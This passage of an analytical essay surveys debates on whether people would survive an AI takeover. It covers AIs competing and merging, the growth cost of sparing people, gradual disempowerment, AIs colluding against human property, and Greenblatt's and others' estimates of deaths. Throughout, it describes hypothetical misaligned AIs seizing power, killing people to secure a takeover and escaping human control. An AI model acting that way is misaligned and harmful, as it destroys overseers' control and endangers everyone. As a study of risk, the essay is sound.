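| Cumulative advantage: past wins make the next one easier | Larger | No |
| Grabbing first: a resource costs much less to seize and defend than it is worth | Larger | No |

Yudkowsky agreed with the factors and added more, such as whether competitors can keep binding agreements to share what they win.

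Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry spread more evenly, mainly because information leaked. He thought this was a good sign for the future. But leaks mostly helped groups that could adopt the new methods, and farmers still displaced hunters. Similarly, the factors that keep AIs roughly equal to each other might not narrow the gap between AIs and people.

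### Allies, customers and gaps

An AI might want people as allies against another AI. Suppose the side with more total strength wins. People can then decide which of two AIs wins only if the gap between the AIs is smaller than people's strength. With strengths of 47 and 43 for the AIs and 10 for people, either AI wins if people join it. With 55, 35 and 10, the stronger AI wins even if people join the weaker one. If people's strength falls to 0.1, the AIs have to be almost equal for human help to matter. People would be more useful as allies if they controlled something that strength alone couldn't replace, such as the power plants that a rival's computers ran on.

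Rivalry between AIs also helps people who have something to sell. If a piece of land is worth 100 to one AI and 90 to another, its owner can expect at least 90, whereas a single AI could offer much less. This competition raises rents more reliably than wages, because cheap machines would still hold wages down.

Shared rules could protect people even if no AI wanted them as allies or customers. Hanson expected robots to respect human property because the same law would keep the peace among the robots. Suppose an AI owns resources worth 1,000 and would have to spend 1 to help punish a rival that has robbed people. Helping is worthwhile if letting the theft pass would raise the AI's own chance of losing everything by more than 0.1 percentage points, so even a small added risk could be reason enough. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) makes a broader case for liberal institutions, but concedes that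 they may need radical changes to bring AIs into the economic and political order.

A different hope is that specialized AIs would leave gaps. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge treats a world of many AIs as an ecology. He gives several reasons why no single organism has taken over the oceans:

- Energy spent on one ability isn't available for another, which favours specialists.
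- Each new species creates openings for others.
- When one species becomes very common, other species gain by specializing against it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge compares it to a coalition forming against a leader.

He adds that there is a big difference between being more powerful than anybody and being more powerful than everybody.

These are good reasons to expect many kinds of AI, but weaker reasons to expect people to persist alongside them. The variety of plankton shows that many species can coexist, but not that any particular species will survive. More competitors can also leave fewer resources unused. If each AI used a random 30 percent of the resources people need, one AI would leave 70 percent untouched, three would leave about 34 percent, and ten would leave about 3 percent.

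### What restraint costs in a race

Sparing people uses resources that a less scrupulous AI could invest in its own growth. Suppose two equally large AIs can each grow by 10 percent per period, but one spends 0.1 percent of everything it owns each period on sparing people, so its growth falls to 9.9 percent. After 1,000 periods it is about 40 percent as large as its rival, because (1.099/1.1)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.40.

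The result is very different if the cost doesn't rise with the AI's size:

| Cost of sparing people | Size relative to rival after 100 periods | After 1,000 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent of its holdings in every period | 91% | 40% | 1% |
| A fixed amount in every period, equal to 0.1 percent of its starting holdings | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| A single delay of one period | 91% | 91% | 91% |

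Keeping people alive would mostly resemble the last two rows. The fixed amount of sunlight reaching Earth would become a smaller and smaller share of a growing AI's resources. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt treats the burden on the AI largely as a delay to industrial expansion. The first row could still apply while all the AI's industry was on Earth, because limits on heat, pollution and land use would slow every new factory.

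Leaving people in charge would probably resemble the first row for much longer. An AI that waited for humans to approve its decisions would lose time in every period, however large it became. Competition therefore seems likely to threaten human influence for longer than it threatens human survival.

A single delay can still be dangerous if it comes at the wrong moment. If industry doubled every month, an AI that waited one month would be half the size of a rival that didn't, and might be too weak to defend itself or the people it had spared. Greenblatt points out that a very slight wish to keep people alive wouldn't be enough if an AI was so impatient that it would lose much more than a millionth of what it valued by waiting a month. Rivals could force a patient AI to act as if it were impatient.

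Physical limits make the compounding less severe than it appears in the table. At 10 percent growth per period, an AI would go from using one terawatt to using the Sun's entire output in about 350 periods, and a restrained AI would still be 73 percent as large as its rival by then. After that, the restrained AI keeps its share if it can easily defend its resources. Otherwise it may go on losing them to its rival, just as the limit on total savings in Hardin's bank didn't protect the poorer depositor.

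### A protected Earth among growing rivals

In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025), the LessWrong writer Raemon guesses that most biological humans would die or die out within about 10 to 80 years, even if AI improves gradually, AIs are somewhat nice, defensive systems stop runaway AIs, and Earth starts out as a protected zone.

The argument starts from how easily digital minds can be copied and changed. Among many lineages, at least one will probably be "grabby", meaning it tries to take as much as it can. Its descendants will tend to be grabby too, and will own more than those of restrained lineages. Earth may be left alone while unclaimed resources remain in the solar system, but once they run out, the protected zone becomes an obvious target. All this could happen quickly by human standards, because AIs that think hundreds or thousands of times faster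 than people could go through many generations in a year.

Raemon writes that one grabby lineage is enough. That may be true eventually, but how soon depends on how much restraint slows the other AIs' growth. A grabby lineage that starts at a thousandth of the restrained AIs' combined size and grows by 10 percent per period would need about 7,600 periods to catch up if they grow by 9.9 percent, but only about 150 if they grow by 5 percent. So if sparing people slows growth only slightly, the restrained AIs have a long time to notice the problem and act together.

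Raemon agrees that AIs could probably solve the problem by coordinating, but only if they did so early. After many generations of selection, the dominant AIs might no longer care about what the agreement was supposed to protect.

One reader of the essay objected that if a region of space can have an unbeatable defence, people whose rivals outgrow them would lose the distant galaxies but not their lives. Another thought the outcome could be bad even without evolution, because a few people in control of powerful AIs could mistreat everyone else. A third defended proceeding without a long-term plan, arguing that nobody watching the first steam engines in 1712 could have planned a safe route to the present, and that concentrating power in order to control the future might produce a tyranny with no escape. That is a strong objection to giving anyone complete control, but it doesn't make unrestrained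 competition any safer.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose out to competition even if no AI tries to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People also have more direct controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of influence to weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought.

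When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others too. A government that got most of its revenue from automated companies could ignore a strike without losing much income, and those companies could spend their profits on shaping public opinion. If companies that leave decisions to AI consistently beat those that leave them to people, competition may push managers to hand over decisions even when most of them would prefer that nobody did.

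*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AIs. If these teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values. This change may be hard to see at first because people would still appear to be doing the work.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their position weakening can organize, vote for restrictions or refuse to use a technology. He expects fear of advanced AI to cause major social conflict, possibly before the AI arrives.

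This is a gap in any scenario in which society slides towards disaster without opposition. But opposition needs leverage, and a strike is useless against an employer that no longer needs workers. Jedlička's objection is therefore a better reason to doubt the early stages of the decline than to expect a recovery from the late ones. If the decline did run its course, people would at first survive but have no influence. Whether they also lost the means to live would depend on what they still owned and could defend.

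Richard Ngo thinks economic reasoning tends to hide this kind of danger. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), he defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. He argues that political power depends on what would happen in the worst case, whereas economists usually ask what a small change would gain or lose. In his example, moving American manufacturing abroad made goods cheaper but left even most US military supply chains dependent on Chinese production.

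Ngo mentions paying AIs to cooperate as another idea from economic thinking, without saying what is wrong with it. The likely problem is that people can learn little from the payments about what they could do if the AIs stopped cooperating. For example, buying all food from AI-run farms might be efficient, but people who had given up farming could starve if the farms stopped selling. Several competing suppliers would reduce this danger, provided they didn't all stop at once.

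Some readers replied that economics already covers much of what Ngo finds missing. Game theory explains how threats and promises become credible when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, and economists have studied how trust and national identity affect growth. This is a fair correction, but repeated dealings would help people only if they could still reward or punish AIs. Another reader argued that a country can keep its factories by subsidizing them, without giving up free trade. Similarly, people could pay to maintain some farms and power plants outside AI control, although a hostile AI might still be able to destroy them.

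### What the strong would need in order to agree

According to Millidge, cooperation tends to develop when the parties have roughly equal power and something to gain from each other. They also need to be able to communicate, remember who kept past agreements, and catch and punish those who cheat.

AIs might meet most of these conditions better than people do. They could exchange internal states directly instead of using language, inspect each other's code, and keep records indefinitely. But hardly any of this extends to people, who think slowly by comparison and would have little power to offer or withhold. One reader of the transcript saw no good reason to expect the AIs' coalitions to include humans. Millidge hopes that brain-computer interfaces would let people take part, but while these might help with communication, they wouldn't make people as powerful as the AIs.

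Not every AI will want an agreement. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from an arms race, which people often confuse with it. In an arms race, all sides would prefer to spend less, so they can all gain from a deal. But an AI that valued growth and consumption for their own sake would lose from any deal that slowed it down. Carlsmith calls such values "locust-like", though he came to regret the label.

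The usual remedy is to stop such AIs from arising or becoming strong, but this requires so much control that it could itself become tyranny. One respondent to Carlsmith estimates that leaving the locust-like AIs alone would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 percent, and by more if attackers have the advantage in space. That figure is a personal guess about the whole future, and we can infer little from it about whether people would survive.

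Carlsmith also lists the need to protect frail humans as a possible competitive disadvantage for an AI, since a rival could threaten to kill people to win concessions from it.

### Agreements at the expense of the weak

Strong agents that learn to cooperate may do so against everyone else. In 1884 and 1885, representatives of 14 governments, none of them African, met in Berlin to settle rules for claiming territory in Africa. The rules helped the European powers avoid fighting each other. AIs could likewise agree never to rob one another but leave human property unprotected.

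AIs might have three reasons to make such a deal:

- They could divide what people own without fighting over it.
- People might join one AI against another, or build a new AI that upset the balance among the existing ones.
- An AI that left human land alone might worry that a rival would take it and grow stronger.

The last reason has often been fatal to states between two rivals. Fazal found in *State Death* that these buffer states were especially likely to lose their independence. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland in three stages between 1772 and 1795, each taking a share so that the others would not gain too much. Siam stayed independent between British and French colonies, but it had to give up territory to both.

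AIs may also have an option that states lack. Millidge suggests that they could merge into a single mind with goals that all of them accept, and that this might be hard to reverse. If they did, people would lose any protection that depended on rivalry between the AIs, and would keep only what at least one AI had made a condition of merging.

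## How much concern for the weaker side would be enough

If several AIs merged, or one defeated the rest, a single AI could end up with a decisive advantage. People couldn't threaten it, and they would have nothing to sell that it couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere. Their survival would then depend on whether the AI cared about them, and how much.

### What sparing people would cost

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argued that an AI with no concern for people would kill them, both for their resources and to stop them from building a rival. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares should have used numbers, and guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could ever reach. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than that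 on minor goals, such as helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival could determine whether the AI kills people.

Soares answered that his essay was only about an AI that doesn't care at all. He also thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good goals.

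Most of the cost that Christiano had in mind is delay. An AI that built industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and one that avoided this would start spreading through space a little later. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies move out of reach each year. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year, which gives these costs:

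| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| 5 years | 1 in a billion |

Christiano's range therefore corresponds to a delay of two days to five years. His guess was closer to a month than a year.

These figures apply only to a patient AI. If an AI valued results 5 percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce their value by about 1 part in 240. To accept that delay, it would have to care about people roughly 250 million times as much as a patient AI would need to.

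Guarding against the rival superintelligence that Soares worries about would take few extra resources if the AI is already strong enough. One reader pointed out that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that the guards would use little energy compared with the people they watched.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) asks how many people would die if misaligned AIs, meaning ones that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power. He distinguishes three causes of death: industrial growth, the takeover itself, and AIs that want people dead as an end in itself.

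Industrial growth would kill everyone if the AI did nothing to protect them, for example by heating the planet until the oceans boiled. But the AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, then move people into them before continuing. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving the Earth would take longer, though he still expects it to use less than a billionth of all resources. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might use only a trillionth.

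He then estimates the chance that people survive this growth:

1. The AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive: about 85 percent.
2. A slight motive isn't enough: about 20 percent. The AI might be impatient or caught in a race that punishes restraint. It might also never get around to helping, just as large organizations neglect goals that are cheap but unimportant to them. This leaves 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70 percent.
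3. The AI has a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of its resources: about 30 percent. This lowers the 20 percent in the previous step to about 15, and raises the result to 72 percent.
4. The AI might not want to grow quickly at all, which raises the result a little further, to about 75 percent.

That leaves a 25 percent chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity. Greenblatt's estimates for all three causes are:

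| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |

The takeover figures assume that industrial growth doesn't kill everyone. Together, the estimates give about a 25 percent chance of extinction. In the other 75 percent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die on average, so the expected death toll is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of humanity.

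Slight concern would do much less to prevent deaths during the takeover. Suppose that killing most people would raise an AI's chance of success by one percentage point. By sparing them, it would give up a hundredth of everything it hoped to gain, about 600 million times what it would lose from a month's delay. An AI with a decisive advantage would not face this choice, but it might have faced it earlier, while it was still gaining power. Greenblatt therefore expects more deaths if the AIs are weaker when they take over, and some deaths from failed attempts. But an AI might avoid killing people to keep human allies for a while.

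The AI seems less likely to kill people as an end in itself. Training involves people constantly, so an AI could end up with strong preferences about them and might satisfy these by changing people beyond recognition, which Greenblatt counts as death if they didn't consent. But he thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

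All of these numbers are personal judgements, and Greenblatt's have changed. In a comment on Soares's essay, he gave a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people. He later lowered this to about 20 percent.

### Caring slightly and giving a slight share

Some readers objected that an AI could care slightly about people without spending even a slight share of its resources on them. Whether it would spend anything depends on the form its concern takes. Human survival might have a term of its own in the AI's utility function:

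U = s + kh

Here s is the share of reachable resources that the AI uses for its other goals, h is 1 if people survive and 0 if they don't, and k measures how much their survival matters to the AI. The AI spares people if k is greater than the share it would lose by doing so. If that share is 1 in 60 billion, a k of one billionth is 60 times the level above which the AI spares them. This is the theorem on limited caring applied to a case where the AI would gain very little by not sparing people.

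Another AI might instead judge every use of matter by what each kilogram achieves:

U = am₁ + bm₂

Now let m₁ be the matter in the AI's machines and m₂ the matter that people use to live. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.99, so the AI values a kilogram used by people almost as much as a kilogram of machines. It still gives people nothing, because it can always do slightly better by using the matter for another machine. It therefore keeps no one alive, while the AI with a k of one billionth does, even though that AI seems to care far less about people.

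Diminishing returns would change the result. If the AI maximized ln m₁ + b ln m₂, with b equal to one billionth, it would devote about a billionth of its matter to people. Many people imagine roughly this outcome when they hear that an AI cares a little, but it requires this kind of utility function as well as some concern.

Even a separate term for human survival may not be enough if its value is a fixed amount instead of a share of the total. In separate work, Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars. A month's delay would therefore put about 17 billion of them out of reach. An AI that would give up a million stars to save humanity might seem extremely generous, but it would not accept a month's delay to do so.

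Greenblatt replied that by a slight motive he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large the total. He considers this natural because people often behave this way. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His reply clears up the ambiguity but makes the 85 percent harder to accept, because that figure must now be the chance of this specific kind of concern. Human behaviour is limited evidence about what training would produce in an AI.

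### Concern for the wrong thing

An AI might also set aside enough resources for people but use those resources in ways people wouldn't want. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares such an AI to human conservationists. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve people might similarly edit them to suit its other preferences.

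The supplement lists other ways a small amount of concern could go wrong. An AI might grant every human wish without safeguards, including a wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. It might give every animal the same weight as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, because these tiny worms are so numerous.

In a later exchange with Soares, Christiano argued more simply that most people trying to help a weaker species would try something else if they saw that it hated their help. They could avoid doing anything as bad as murder without working out what the species would want after ideal reflection. Soares wasn't convinced that an AI would end up with this kind of respect for people's wishes, but he became somewhat more inclined to think that an AI with unintended goals might keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

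Christiano seems to have the better argument about survival, because almost everyone clearly objects to being killed. Soares's examples are a stronger warning about how people would live if they survived.

### Traces of human values

An AI's concern for weaker agents would come most directly from its training. Modern AI systems learn from human writing, and developers train them to treat people well. Christiano also argues that humans are the only highly intelligent species we can observe, and that we spend well over a millionth of our resources on the wishes of weaker creatures. One example isn't much evidence, but it makes it hard to be almost certain that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its own. Competition would seldom remove slight kindness, because it uses so few resources.

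*Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness depends on many details of how our minds work. A very different mind would fill in those details differently, and the result would probably be far from what people would recognize as kindness. Christiano counters that if many separate accidents made humans kind, other minds could have their own accidents with a similar effect.

Christiano took another objection more seriously. Evolution shaped human kindness when our ancestors were much less intelligent, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter. A smart AI can work out when kindness is useful, so it no longer needs to be kind for its own sake. He thinks this would eliminate kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage in training.

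Oliver Habryka, another participant in the exchange, doubted that an AI's concern would survive long reflection. People once cared a great deal about what the gods wanted, but most of those who stopped believing in the gods also stopped caring about their wishes, without feeling that they had become crueller. An AI that came to see "existing people" or "preferences" as confused ideas might lose its concern for them in the same way.

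Good behaviour by current systems doesn't resolve this disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice. It may have several reasons for acting that way, and some may not apply once it can do whatever it likes.

### Payment by others who care

An AI with no concern of its own might still keep people alive if somebody else would pay for it. Greenblatt attributes roughly 60 percent of his confidence in a slight motive to such payments, and 40 percent to the AI's own preferences. The payers could be:

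- Aliens. An AI spreading through space might eventually meet a civilization that cares about humans and will trade for them.
- People elsewhere in reality. If physics allows other branches of history, people may have kept control of AI in some of them. They could use part of their resources for this AI's goals if they predicted that it would spare its own humans. Philosophers call this acausal trade, because the two sides never communicate and each acts on a prediction of what the other will do.
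- Simulators. A civilization could run simulations of AIs that believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that spare people. A real AI might be unable to tell that it wasn't in one of these simulations.

Even an unlikely payment might be enough to persuade an AI to spare people. Suppose an AI that spared people would receive a millionth of all resources if it were in a simulation, and would otherwise lose 1 part in 60 billion of them by waiting a month. Sparing people would be worthwhile if the AI thought the chance that it was in such a simulation was above about 1 in 60,000.

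That calculation leaves out several problems. Simulators have many other uses for their resources and might reward an AI for something unrelated to people. Someone might even reward an AI for hurting people, to carry out a threat. Rewards from people in other branches are possible only if people succeed in some of them, so this protection is weakest if AI is almost impossible to control.

Buyers might also accept scans of people's brains instead of living people. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store the scans and sell them to aliens, perhaps a billion years later. Everyone's body could be destroyed in the meantime, and he points out that most people would call this death.

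### Sceptics and forecasts

One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted most of his reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The reader attributed about 1 percent to preferences from training, 1 percent to trade with other branches, and 5 to 10 percent to trade with aliens. With 15 percent in place of Greenblatt's 85 percent, and a slight motive still failing a fifth of the time, people would have only about a 12 percent chance of surviving industrial growth. Most of the disagreement about industrial growth therefore comes from the estimate of how likely an AI is to care at all.

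MacAskill is more optimistic than Greenblatt. In a response to Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), he says he thinks that if AI disempowers humanity, the human species has a more than 50 percent chance of surviving past 2100, and perhaps 80 percent or more. He estimates that civilization uses about one ten-trillionth of the solar system's resources, and that it would be enough for a tiny fraction of AIs to care a tiny amount about humans.

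That last step assumes the other AIs would let the caring ones protect people. The resource figure also understates the sacrifice involved, because it leaves out the delay to industry from moving people to safety or keeping the Earth habitable.

Other forecasters expect nearly everyone to live or nearly everyone to die. Linch, another participant in the discussion of Hutchinson's post, finds a death rate below 5 percent or above 95 percent more plausible than anything like 35 percent. Levin, writing on LessWrong, gives these probabilities:

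| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 percent of people die | 63% |
| Between 1 and 99 percent die | 8% |
| Everyone dies, or a tiny fraction survives in something like a zoo | 29% |

Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. If they saw that an AI's industry was about to make the Earth uninhabitable, they would either stop the AI or become a threat worth exterminating. He also expects human defences to fail all at once. Hospitals, armies and power grids can keep deaths low for a long time, but deaths can rise quickly once these systems collapse.

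This is a good argument against scenarios in which billions of people die while the rest look on. It is less convincing if the AI already has a decisive advantage, because resistance would hardly threaten it. If such an AI cared only about preserving the species, it could also move some people into shelters and leave the rest.

Levin's 63 percent is also less reassuring about a takeover than it looks. He calculates that an average of 89 percent of people would die if AI took over, and his table gives that figure if the 63 percent consists almost entirely of futures without a takeover. Counting half of humanity as dead in the middle row, the calculation is (29 + 4)/37 ≈ 89 percent.

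### Life without power

People often compare estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, even though the estimates can refer to different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some people mean literal extinction while others include other disasters. Someone who expected an AI to seize all power but keep people alive could give a very high or very low number, depending on the definition.

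The slight concern in these estimates would not give people a real share of power. In Greenblatt's scenarios, the AIs already hold effectively all the power, and if their concern were very slight, they might still destroy the biosphere while people lived in shelters. Soares concedes that humanity might get a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, but he doesn't think this matters much compared with losing the rest of the universe.

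Conditions could improve later. Greenblatt thinks a patient AI would lose far less from giving people an entire star after a few decades than from the initial delay. But people would have no way to claim the star, or to keep it if the AI changed its mind.
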